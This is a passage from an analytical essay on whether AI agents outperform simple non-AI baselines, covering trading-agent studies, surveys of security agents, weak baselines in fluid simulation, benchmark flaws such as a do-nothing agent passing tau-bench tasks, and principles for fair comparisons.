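Agents were better at following instructions than at picking stocks. In a smaller test with nine stocks and index funds, Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% of its money in cash whenever the market looked uncertain or risky. The instruction reduced the share of its money in stocks in all six pairs of runs, by an average of 30.3 percentage points. The portfolio's largest drop from a peak was 9.4 points smaller. Wang concludes that people should use agents to carry out a strategy they already trust.

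That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The rule required the agent to move at most 30% of its money out of stocks, and only on uncertain days, so an average fall of 30.3 points means it held more cash than the rule required. A script would have kept exactly 30% in cash, at almost no cost. An agent might be worth its cost for rules that are hard to program, such as avoiding companies whose managers keep changing their story, but the study did not compare an agent with a script on any such rule.

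### Would a stronger agent do better?

Wang's models were small or mid-size, made one decision a week and could not search the web or use other tools. They chose only among very large companies, whose prices react quickly to news. Three of the six models ran only once per period in each version of the test. The results therefore provide little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, about trading small companies' stocks or about agents with private data.

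*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) reports that special training raised a small model's forecasting score from 24.0 to 47.0 and a larger model's to 54.7, above the leading general models it tested. However, the main test favored cases where the available evidence agreed with the later price move. The study also did not measure what a portfolio would have earned after trading costs, which can exceed the gains from forecasts that are right more often than chance.

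### Live tests

In a live test, agents trade as prices and news arrive, so they can't benefit from remembering what happened or seeing a headline early. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a live test run with simulated money in August and September 2025. Four kinds of agent, each with five language models, made daily trading decisions on Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, Bitcoin and Ether. The baseline was to buy each asset and hold it. The researchers conclude that agents "consistently outperform simple buy & hold strategies".

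Their own results contradict this. Of the 80 combinations of agent, model and asset, only 23 earned more than buying and holding:

| Asset | Return from holding | Agents that earned more |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 46.9% | 0 of 20 |
| Ether | 18.6% | 5 of 20 |
| Bitcoin | 0.7% | 2 of 20 |
| BioMarin | −6.9% | 16 of 20 |

Most of the wins were on BioMarin, the only asset that fell, so an agent could win there just by staying out of the market. Ten of the 23 wins came from one kind of agent, which got identical results with all five models.

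Qian and colleagues account for risk by reporting the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return by how much returns fluctuate. The best agent on Tesla earned 40.8% with a Sharpe ratio of 6.47, while holding the stock earned 46.9% with a ratio of 6.00. Some investors would accept a lower return for less fluctuation, but two months of data can't establish such a small difference in the ratio. In Wang's benchmark, the typical 95% interval for a run's Sharpe ratio was 3.9 wide, even with about a year of data. Returns from two runs of the same model also differed by 5.2 percentage points on average, and the live test has no comparable measure of luck.

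The scoring does not deduct trading costs, so it overstates the returns of agents that trade every day. If the software followed the published formula, it also counted each day of holding as a zero return, which would understate what an agent earned by keeping a rising stock.

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models on 15 US stocks for 50 trading days from August to October 2025. Every model made money, with returns between 1.78% and 6.25%. The main results include no index fund or equal-weight portfolio, so they don't show whether any model beat the market.

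To check whether the agents were guessing at random, the researchers recalculated the returns with each decision delayed. For stocks, a two-day delay raised the average return very slightly, so the timing of the decisions doesn't seem to have helped. On a prediction market, where people bet on events, delays made results worse, but 17 of the 21 models lost money there anyway.

In a later live contest, agents traded US stocks every hour from November 2025. The organisers' paper, *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026), reports that leading models often struggled to turn their financial knowledge into profitable trades.

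### Agents on customers' accounts

Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, followed agents that customers had set up on two platforms for trading cryptocurrency products rather than stocks. On the first, 3,505 accounts traded real money for 21 days in early 2026, and 16.2% finished with a profit. Between June and August, several hundred agents on the second platform bet on price movements, most with simulated money.

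The study compares the second group with people trading on the same exchange. Over one week, 15% of the agents were ahead, compared with 53% of the people's accounts. The people came from the exchange's leaderboard, so they may have been better than average, but the gap is large. The study does not compare either group with an index or with buying and holding.

A fixed rule did beat the agents at one part of trading, deciding when to close a position. If a script had closed every position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain, the average position would have returned 39 basis points more than it did under the agent. It still would not have made a profit, and neither would it have under any of the other 15 exit rules the researchers tried.

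Barton and colleagues also replayed 416 trading situations to three models, including Claude Fable 5, and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. Fable cost $203.61 to run, while one of the cheaper models cost $8.25. At least for short-term cryptocurrency trades, the stronger model doesn't seem to have been worth the extra cost.

Individual success stories are hard to interpret. 凤凰网 describes Joel Rieger, an amateur whose hand-written options program did little better than an index fund. A version that used AI lost 25% last year. After changing the strategy, Rieger reported a gain of about 14% so far in 2026, ahead of the market. Rieger keeps only about 5% of the portfolio in the program and wants to keep most of the rest in index funds.

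### What 18 trading studies documented

*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether 18 studies documented enough for a reader to believe their reported returns. The 18 are 13 trading systems, one benchmark, two market simulators and two proposed designs without trading results. Some criteria did not apply to every study.

| What the study should document | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
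|---|---|---|---|
| When each piece of information became available | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| What the model might remember about the period | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| How the researchers chose the stocks | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Trading costs | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| How they chose the final version, and repeated runs | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Results in at least two market periods | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The last row is uncertain because, according to the review's text, only four studies met that standard. Xu and colleagues chose the sample by hand, so the counts don't show how common these gaps are across the field. Missing documentation also doesn't prove that a return was false.

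FinMem chose its risk setting by checking which one earned the most during the test itself, which a trader could not have known in advance. Of the ten studies that used real market prices and gave clear dates, eight had no continuous test as long as a year.

Trading costs can also change a result a lot. Xu and colleagues cite an attempt to reproduce another system, TradingAgents, on five stocks over one year, in which the Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after them. Trading costs affect an index fund much less because it rarely trades.

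## How often studies of agents include a non-AI tool

An index fund is an easy comparison to include in a study because anyone can look up its returns. In most other fields, researchers have to install the old tool, configure it and run it on the same tasks as the agent, and many don't.

### A count from computer security

Computer security has many established tools, such as scanners that search code for known kinds of flaw. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers on security agents, published between January 2023 and March 2026, and recorded which comparisons each one made. A paper could make several comparisons, and four made none.

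| The paper compared its agent with | Papers |
|---|---|
| Non-AI tools | 36 |
| Other agent systems | 28 |
| Earlier machine-learning methods | 27 |
| The same agent with parts removed | 26 |
| People | 12 |
| A language model without the agent software | 9 |

The first row covers scanners, testing programs, written procedures for handling incidents and other non-AI automation. Nie and colleagues value these comparisons because they help show whether an agent improves on established automation or merely produces plausible text. Non-AI tools are the most common comparison, but almost two thirds of the papers don't include one. Only three papers compare their agent with both a non-AI tool and people, and 55 of the 100 compare it with neither.

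The figure of 36 is approximate. One paper in that row compares its agent with four older testing tools, at least one of which uses reinforcement learning, a form of AI. The row for earlier machine learning also includes a comparison with older code-repair methods, some of which may not use AI. Sixty papers appear in at least one of these two rows, so 60% is a more generous estimate of how often researchers tested an agent against older automation.

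A missing comparison isn't always a fault, because some of the papers study attacks on AI systems, for which there may be no established tool. The survey also left out preprints. The share of papers with a comparison could be lower among those, since reviewers sometimes ask for extra comparisons.

Like the review of 18 trading studies, this survey counts what researchers reported. It doesn't count how often the agent outperformed the non-AI tool, or check whether that tool was properly configured. The 64 papers without a non-AI tool are evidence that researchers habitually omit the comparison, but they don't show that any of those agents would have done worse than such a tool.

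### Weak baselines in fluid simulation

Including the old tool helps little if researchers set it up badly. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) examines this problem in fluid simulation, a field unrelated to agents. Engineers simulate fluids with programs called solvers, which typically divide space into a grid and calculate how the fluid moves. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Since about 2016, researchers have trained neural networks to do the same job faster.

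McGreivy and Hakim found 82 articles, available by April 2023, that compared the speed of a machine-learning method with that of a standard solver. Researchers claimed a win in 76 articles, reported a loss in four, and found similar or mixed results in two. Of the 76 claimed wins, 60 (79%) relied on a weak baseline. This count is conservative because McGreivy and Hakim did not classify unclear cases as weak.

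They propose two rules for a fair comparison:

- Compare the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time.
- Use a standard solver that is efficient for the problem in question.

An invented example shows why the first rule matters. A solver takes 100 seconds and has an error of 0.1%, while a neural network takes one second and has an error of 2%. The network looks 100 times faster, but if the user can accept a 2% error, the solver can use a coarser grid and might finish in half a second. Without this rule, even running the same solver on a coarser grid could count as a 100-fold speedup. The second rule matters because some solvers are hundreds of times faster than others on the same problem, and choosing a good one takes expertise that machine-learning researchers may not have.

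McGreivy and Hakim also reran the comparisons from ten articles with stronger solvers. The solver outperformed the neural network in seven of them. One network that had been 1,000 times faster than the original solver was ten times slower than the stronger one. In another case, the network's advantage fell from 1,000 times to seven times, which is still useful. The ten were mostly well-known articles on fairly simple problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

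Tests of agents can break the same rules, as the shopping test against basic keyword search did.

### Selective publication

Researchers may also leave out a comparison because they know their method would do worse. McGreivy and Hakim tested for this. Of the 76 articles that claimed an advantage over standard solvers, 61 (80%) mentioned it in the abstract. They then took a random sample of 60 articles about a different machine-learning method, which researchers in the field know is slower than standard solvers. Only five of those articles mentioned the comparison in the abstract, and 53 didn't report it anywhere.

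If agent researchers behave the same way, published comparisons will make agents look better than they are. Suppose 100 teams each test an agent against an old tool, and half of the agents win. If 90% of the winning teams publish their results but only 30% of the losing teams do, readers will see 45 wins and 15 losses, a success rate of 75%.

Selection can also make agents look worse than they are. A team may skip the old tool because it obviously can't do the task, so the agent's easy win goes unrecorded. A paper in which a simple method beats a famous AI system also attracts attention, as happened with Google Flu Trends. Benchmark designers have a reason to publish agents' failures too, since a test that every agent passes is not much use. If teams published 90% of the losses and 30% of the wins, agents that won half of all comparisons would seem to lose three-quarters of them.

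The fluid articles are good evidence that researchers in that field hide losses, but nobody can tell from a count of published papers which effect is stronger for agents. One remedy McGreivy and Hakim recommend is the registered report, in which, before anyone has the results, a journal reviews a study's design and agrees to publish the study.

### Passing a test by doing nothing

The simplest program to compare an agent with is one that does nothing. Such a program did better than expected on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a language model plays the customer. The agent talks to this customer, follows the company's rules, and can look up and change records in a database. At the end, software compares the database with the state it should be in. For some tasks, it also checks whether the agent's replies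 contain particular text.

The flaw comes from requests that the agent should refuse. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking, sees that the rules forbid a refund and tells the customer, leaving the database unchanged. An agent that never replies also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes too if the task requires no particular text.

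*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. The leading agents of 2024 passed fewer than half of the tasks. Requiring certain text in the agent's replies doesn't always prevent undeserved passes, because the text may be as trivial as "4", and an agent could pass by sending the customer everything in the database.

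The do-nothing agent looks even better when every one of several attempts must succeed, because it gets the same result each time. Its score over eight attempts is still 38%, close to the 43% calculated earlier for an agent that succeeds nine times out of ten.

The points for leaving the database unchanged measure something a company would care about, since an agent that wrongly pays refunds would lose them. But an agent that crashes gets the same score as one that politely and correctly refuses.

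It is unclear whether anyone has fixed the affected tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, published seven months after the flaw was reported, still used τ-bench and described the benchmark's database comparison as rigorous. That doesn't prove the flaw remained, because the tasks could have changed while the scoring method stayed the same. Anyone using the benchmark can check for free by running an agent that does nothing.

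### Scripts and agents on a power grid

Some recent benchmarks include non-AI tools for comparison. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tests a problem that power companies face, which is working out which failures would overload the rest of the grid. It uses a small model grid in which any two of 46 connections can fail together, giving 1,035 possible pairs. The task is to find the 20 worst pairs while simulating at most 80, and the benchmark repeats it with eight variations in supply and demand.

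A simple script ranked the pairs by how heavily loaded the two connections were before they failed, simulated the top 80, and found 52% of the worst pairs on average. GPT-5.5 found 30%, and three open models found between 1% and 8%. Picking 80 of the 1,035 pairs at random found 8%, as expected. The gap between the script and GPT-5.5 is probably not due to luck (p is about 0.03), but all eight variations used the same grid, so the result might not hold on another one.

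GPT-5.5 could have matched the script, because the agents could request the same ranking and simulate its top 80 pairs. Qwen3.5, an open model, found only 8%, apparently by following this strategy with a different ranking, based on a quick estimate of where the power would flow after a failure.

An engineer might have chosen the wrong ranking too, so the script's win is partly due to hindsight. GPT-5.5 did better than every other script with the same limit, including one that combined three rankings and found 22.5%.

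The limit of 80 also excluded the most obvious alternative, a script that simulates all 1,035 pairs. Mylonas and colleagues used such a script to score the answers, and it necessarily finds all 20. On a grid this small, an operator could do the same and would need neither the ranking nor the agent. Comparing the two is more relevant to large grids, which have too many combinations to simulate.

### Board games

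Language-model agents did much better in *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested 12 combinations of a language model and a harness on ten strategy board games, in three-player matches. A player's score was the percentage of opponents it finished ahead of, so an average player would score 50%.

| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
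| Best agent (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 75.6% |
| Tree search | 44.6% |
| Fixed rules | 10.0% |
| Random moves | 0.8% |

Tree search, a long-established way for computers to play games, plays out many possible continuations from the current position and chooses the move that tends to lead to the best results. The three players without a language model each played 60 matches against pairs of agents, separately from the main contest, so their scores are only roughly comparable with the agents'.

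The random player's score is reassuring because it shows that an agent can't get far on this test without playing sensibly, unlike on τ-bench. The fixed-rules player is a weak baseline because it made a random move about 10% of the time by design.

Tree search was a stronger opponent. It had a higher average than five of the 12 agents and scored above 50% in five of the ten games. In three of those games (*Splendor*, *Azul* and *Brass: Birmingham*), it scored higher than the agent with the best overall average, though six matches per game are too few to settle which was stronger. In *Wingspan* it lost to every opponent. Zhang and colleagues limited it to 1,024 simulated continuations and about 30 seconds per decision, and it might have done better with more. The best agent used about $15 of computing per match.

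Agents built on the strongest models beat tree search convincingly, but a program without a language model would often have played better than agents built on the weaker ones.

### A delivery market

*Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?* (Danassis, 2025) tested programs that language models had written. Each program ran a delivery company with two vehicles. In every match, two companies bid for 50 delivery jobs and then planned their routes. Each job went to the lower bidder, and the company with the higher profit won the match.

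GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1 each wrote ten programs. These competed against 12 programs by graduate students at EPFL, a Swiss university, and five simple baselines by members of a laboratory there. All 17 opposing programs dated from before ChatGPT. The models wrote their code before the matches and made no decisions during them, so the matches tested the models' programming rather than their performance as agents.

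In more than 38,000 matches, students' programs took the top five places. The best student program won 97% of its matches, and the best model-written program won 85%. Of the 40 model-written programs, 33 finished below a baseline that estimated the average cost of ten made-up jobs and then bid that amount for every real one. Sixteen finished below a baseline that used only one of its two vehicles.

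The figure of 33 combines models with very different results. Six of GPT-5's ten programs finished above the fixed-bid baseline, compared with one of the other models' 30.

The students were also a select group. Eight had reached the last rounds of a class tournament, and Danassis added four whose programs did well against the baselines. Four of the 12 still finished below the fixed-bid baseline, and a random sample of students would probably have done worse. However, the test favored the models in one respect by letting them fix their bugs beforehand, while a student's program lost any match in which it crashed.

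The researchers also asked GPT-5 Pro to improve the winning student's code, and the new version came tenth. All of these models date from 2025, and language models have since become much better at programming, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones. The five baselines are still useful because anyone can test a newer model's program against them.

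## Arguments for and against using the old tool as the yardstick

Companies leave out the comparison about as often as researchers do. Among the practitioners with deployed agents whom Pan and colleagues surveyed, only 39% had compared the agent with existing software or with people doing the work, and 26% said no meaningful baseline existed. Of those who had evaluated an alternative, 83% preferred the agent. That is weak evidence for agents, because the survey covered agents in pilot or live use, and a company whose agent did worse than a script would probably have dropped it before that stage.

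The 26% come closest to rejecting the old tool as a yardstick. Outright rejection seems rare, but there are reasonable arguments for giving the old tool less weight.

### What a buyer gains

The basic argument for the comparison is that a buyer gains only the difference between the agent and whatever would otherwise do the job. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, apply this to individual decisions. In their terms, a counterfactual hit is a good decision that happened only because of the AI, and a counterfactual miss is a poor decision that the AI caused.

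Suppose the office's search box finds the right contract in 80 of 100 cases and an agent finds it in 88. The agent might have succeeded in 12 cases that the search box got wrong and failed in four that it got right. The office gains eight correct results, but the manager who chose the agent may hear much more about the four new errors. If each new error hurts the manager as much as four added successes help, the agent looks like a net loss to the manager. Lehner and Yeo conclude that using AI can often benefit the people it is meant for and still be a bad bet for whoever has to approve it.

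It isn't always obvious what would do the job without the agent. In the breast clinic study, the specialist had been downloading reports by hand, so the script was another new option, not the existing tool. The agent did worse than the script, but it would presumably still have saved the specialist a lot of time. Since the clinic could have had either, it should compare the two, including setup costs. A buyer should measure an agent against the best alternative they could realistically have, which is often the tool they already use.

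### Easy tests

A simple tool's high score can also show that a test is too easy, as with the search agent that solved about half of a sample of WebVoyager tasks. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Agents That Matter* that a lookup table could in principle score 100% on many agent benchmarks.

They found a milder version of this problem in STeP, then the top agent on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of sites such as Reddit. STeP solved 35.8% of the tasks, over ten percentage points more than the next agent, using routines its developers had written for those tasks. To reach a Reddit user's profile, for example, it added a fixed ending to the site's address. A script would do the same, and both would fail if Reddit changed its addresses. Benchmark designers can prevent this by holding back tasks unlike the ones developers have seen, but only five of the 17 agent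 benchmarks in the study had suitable held-back tasks or planned to add them.

However, easy tasks are a fault only if the test is meant to measure something harder. STeP's routines would work well for a company that needs the same few Reddit pages every day, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that the routines made sense for what STeP's developers wanted. If a simple tool does well on a fair sample of a company's work, the result shows that the work is easy, which is worth knowing before buying an agent.

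### Cost beside accuracy

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that tests should report cost beside accuracy, because developers can raise accuracy by spending more. Their example was HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. One of their baselines asked a language model for a program up to five times, increasing the randomness slightly each time, and stopped once a program passed the example tests supplied with the problem. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the best of three elaborate agents, which debugged their failed programs, reflected on them or explored alternatives. Two of those agents cost over 50% more than the baseline, and the third cost over 50 times more. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had proposed such an agent and compared it with this kind of retrying.

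This baseline also uses a language model, so the result is not evidence about incumbent tools. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that planning and reflection might help on harder problems. But more recent work supports their point about cost. In a simulation described in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026), two ways of running an agent both completed every task, and one cost 85% less because it opened files only when needed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a comparison in which the choice of harness affected cost far more than it affected success.

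In some jobs, though, running costs hardly matter. Teams told Pan and colleagues that their agents cost almost nothing to run compared with the doctors or senior engineers who would otherwise do the work. That is a good argument when an agent saves an expert's time, but it doesn't justify the most expensive agent on HumanEval, because the alternative there was a program that did about as well for a fiftieth of the price.

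### The rule in medicine

Medicine has a formal version of the comparison. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) requires researchers to test a new treatment against the best proven one. If no proven treatment exists, they may use a placebo or no treatment instead. Even when one exists, they may use a placebo, no treatment or a lesser treatment if they have compelling methodological reasons and participants face no added risk of serious or irreversible harm.

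This rule is partly there to protect the patients in the trial, whereas leaving keyword search out of a benchmark usually harms nobody directly. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), an international guideline, gives a reason that applies better to agents. Comparing a treatment with a placebo can show whether it works at all, but gives little useful information about how it compares with another treatment. A trial with three groups, taking the new treatment, the standard treatment and a placebo, can show both.

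Hospitals use early warning scores where patients are at risk, so the medical rule should apply there if it applies to any AI system. But the NEWS chart is standard, not proven, since the one individually randomised trial of a warning score mentioned earlier found no clear benefit. If an AI score only matched the chart, a hospital would still not know whether either tool was useful.

### Tasks the old tool cannot do

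A common argument against the comparison is that the old tool covers only part of what an agent can do. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, published in April 2025, recommends agents for work that has resisted automation, such as approving refunds or processing insurance claims. In its main example, payment fraud, a traditional program checks each payment against a list of rules, while an agent can consider the context and notice suspicious activity that breaks no rule. The guide gives no figures for this. A bank would need them, since an agent that notices more may also block more honest customers.

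The extra range is worth less if the agent does the old work worse, as the reviewer who gave up on Alexa+ found. A tester can account for both by weighting each kind of request by how often people make it. Suppose 90% of a household's requests are simple commands. The old assistant handles 99% of those and none of the rest, or 89% of all requests. The new one handles 95% of the simple commands and 70% of the rest, or 92.5% of all requests. The new assistant scores higher overall but fails at simple commands five times as often. Some households would reasonably prefer the old one, but they could only learn this from a test that reported the success rate on simple commands as well as the overall score.

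### Setup work and expert tuning

Many comparisons start once the old tool is working, so they leave out the work of getting it running, such as the hours spent building the invoice script. OpenAI adds that some sets of rules become so intricate that every update is expensive and likely to introduce errors.

But agents have hidden setup work too. Some teams in the study by Pan and colleagues spent months collecting and labelling data to test their agents, and another had to keep old models running because newer ones broke its agent. It is fair to count this work for both tools and calculate the break-even point, as in the clinic example.

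Critics can also object that researchers use an expert's version of the old tool, which most people don't have. In fluid simulation, a neural network could be an improvement for an engineer with a slow solver. However, stronger solvers beat most of the neural networks that McGreivy and Hakim retested, so the engineer might gain more by changing solvers. A test without the expert's version would miss this cheaper improvement. Testing both versions would show how much the engineer could gain from either change.

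### Results that go out of date

Language models improve faster than researchers publish, so a study in which an agent loses may be obsolete by the time it appears, as happened with planning. That is a good reason to repeat comparisons rather than skip them. The 360 planning tasks and the planners' scores are still usable, so testing a new model requires running only that model. Kapoor and colleagues say that evaluations for buyers should change over time because prices do. Buyers also have to choose from the models available now. If today's agent loses to the script, the office can keep the script and test again in six months.

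### Using both together

People often use an agent alongside the old tool, so comparing the two head to head may be the wrong test. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes this precise for a person advised by an AI system. If v(H) is the value of the decisions a person makes alone and v(H, A) is the value with the AI's information added, the AI's marginal value is v(H, A) − v(H). This can be larger or smaller than the AI's value when used alone. An AI system that tells an expert only what the expert already knows has a marginal value of about zero, even if it would help a beginner. Improving the system may not help the expert either, if it gets better only at things the expert knows.

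The same formula works when H is an old tool. Google Flu Trends was less accurate than a forecast based on official counts, but adding Google's data to that forecast cut its error by 29%, excluding Google's worst season. A health agency that only compared the two forecasts' accuracy would have discarded useful information.

However, nobody could calculate the 29% without first testing the official forecast alone. Anyone combining an agent with an old tool therefore needs the old tool's score as much as anyone choosing between them. Medical researchers use a similar design, the add-on study, in which every patient keeps the standard treatment and a random group also gets the new one. The FDA guideline notes that this design is useful only when the standard treatment leaves room for improvement, which it almost always does.

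### Developers' advice

Companies that sell agents often tell customers not to use them for simple jobs. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, first published in December 2024, recommends "finding the simplest solution possible" and adding complexity only when it demonstrably improves results. It says a single call to a language model, with search results and examples, is enough for many applications. It recommends agents only for open-ended problems whose steps nobody can predict. Willison, an independent developer, called the warning sensible. OpenAI advises that "a deterministic solution may suffice", meaning software that follows fixed rules, for jobs that don't meet its criteria for an agent.

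Microsoft's *Business plan for AI agents* recommends ordinary code or AI models that don't generate text for fixed, repeatable work, because they are faster, cheaper and more reliable. It also advises companies to record how well the existing process performs before they build anything, and to pause if a pilot misses its targets. IBM advises developers to use an agent where a step requires interpretation, and fixed steps where the logic is settled, the stakes are high or somebody has to audit the output. It says a well-designed system contains both.

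This advice is fairly credible because it could cost the companies some sales, although Microsoft and IBM also sell the alternatives. It is based on experience with customers rather than published tests. In Anthropic's version, the simplest system is usually still a language model, so a developer could follow the advice carefully and never try the search box.

### How the choice of rival changes the result

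The FDA guideline lists several ways to make a drug trial unfair, and each has an equivalent in tests of agents. One is underdosing the old drug, which is like comparing an agent with a weak baseline. Beating an underdosed drug can still show that the new drug works, but not that it is better than the old one. Similarly, an agent that beats a badly configured search engine has shown that it can find documents, but not that it finds them better than a well-configured search engine would.

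Another is recruiting patients whom the old drug has already failed. Suppose the office's search box answers 80 of 100 questions, and an agent answers 65 of those 80 and 10 of the other 20, for a total of 75. The search box is better overall, but if the office tests only the 20 questions the search box couldn't answer, the agent wins ten to nothing. That result is useful for designing a hybrid, since passing those 20 questions to the agent would raise the total to 90, but it would be misleading as a reason to replace the search box. Microsoft's advice to pilot the hardest steps first has the same limitation. It quickly shows whether an agent can cope, but not which tool is better for the whole job.

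Testers can also favor the old tool by choosing only tasks that suit it, such as fetching files from a website that never changes. Timing affects the result too, just as a painkiller trial favors the faster drug if it emphasizes the first hour and the longer-lasting drug if it emphasizes the sixth. If the test is run in an agent's first week, the script may be only half-written, while a test a year later may leave out the labor that went into the script.

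Even the way a benchmark asks its questions can affect the cost comparison. Kapoor and colleagues looked at NovelQA, which gives a language model a whole novel and asks all the questions about it at once. Retrieving only the relevant passages was about as accurate and cost half as much. But readers usually ask one question at a time, and the model then has to process the whole novel for each one. Retrieval cost less than a twentieth as much when used that way, so the benchmark had understated retrieval's cost advantage tenfold.

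### Rules for a fair comparison

Testers can't remove every bias, but a few rules would limit the worst ones:

- Put equal effort into tuning. Each tool's developers should get the same number of hours and the same practice tasks, followed by a test on tasks that none of them have seen. Equal hours can hide an agent's advantage in quick setup, so it helps to report results after one hour as well as after 20.
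- Sample tasks from real use. An office could draw them at random from last month's requests, including those that the old tool can't attempt, and report the two groups separately.
- Count all the costs, including setup, repairs, checking and mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues suggest publishing the number of tokens used, so that readers can redo the sum when prices change.
- Repeat the runs. Kapoor and colleagues found that many published agent scores were higher than the best of their own five attempts to reproduce them. Repetition is expensive, since one pass through a benchmark of 2,000 tasks, at up to $4 each, could cost $8,000. Running a random 200 of those tasks five times would cost at most $4,000 and would show how much the results vary.
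- Enter a hybrid as a third competitor. Without one, the tuning study would have missed Centaur, which had the best average score.

It also helps to state exactly what is being compared. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that benchmarks should declare whether they compare language models inside the same software or compare complete systems. The shared software, or harness, may suit some models better than others, so using it for every model does not guarantee a fair comparison.

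### Buying, scientific claims and risk

How much each argument matters depends on what the comparison is for. Kapoor and colleagues separate evaluations for buyers from evaluations for researchers. A buyer needs to know the actual prices, the labor required for setup, and how the tools perform on a realistic mix of tasks. An expert's version of the old tool matters only if the buyer could get it. The objection that people use both tools together is strong for buyers, because they can keep the old one.

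For a scientific claim, the right comparison depends on exactly what is claimed. A researcher who says that a language model can solve planning problems needs to show that the test can't be passed by guessing or doing nothing, but the model doesn't have to beat a planner. A researcher who says that the model is better than existing methods needs to compare it with the best-tuned planner available, even if few people use that planner. Setup labor and current prices matter much less for either claim. The amount of computing still matters, because a researcher who ignores it could mistake the effect of more attempts for the effect of a better design.

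In risk assessment, the marginal-risk argument uses the old tools to measure how much danger already exists. The comparison should use the tools a likely attacker has, rather than those an expert could build. The attacker will probably use the chatbot and the search engine together, so an add-on design is the natural choice. The speed of progress is a more serious objection here than in buying, because a developer that relies on an old result may release something dangerous, whereas an office may miss a bargain.

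Under the FDA guideline, a trial meant to show that a drug does not cause a side effect should ordinarily include a treatment known to cause it, so that researchers know the trial would have detected the effect. The same approach could improve trials that compare a chatbot with the internet. The laboratory trial of novices, for example, could add a third group with an expert tutor. If the tutored group clearly did better than the internet group, a tie between the chatbot and internet groups would be more reassuring. If even the tutored group did no better, the trial was probably too small or too hard to detect any help the chatbot gave.
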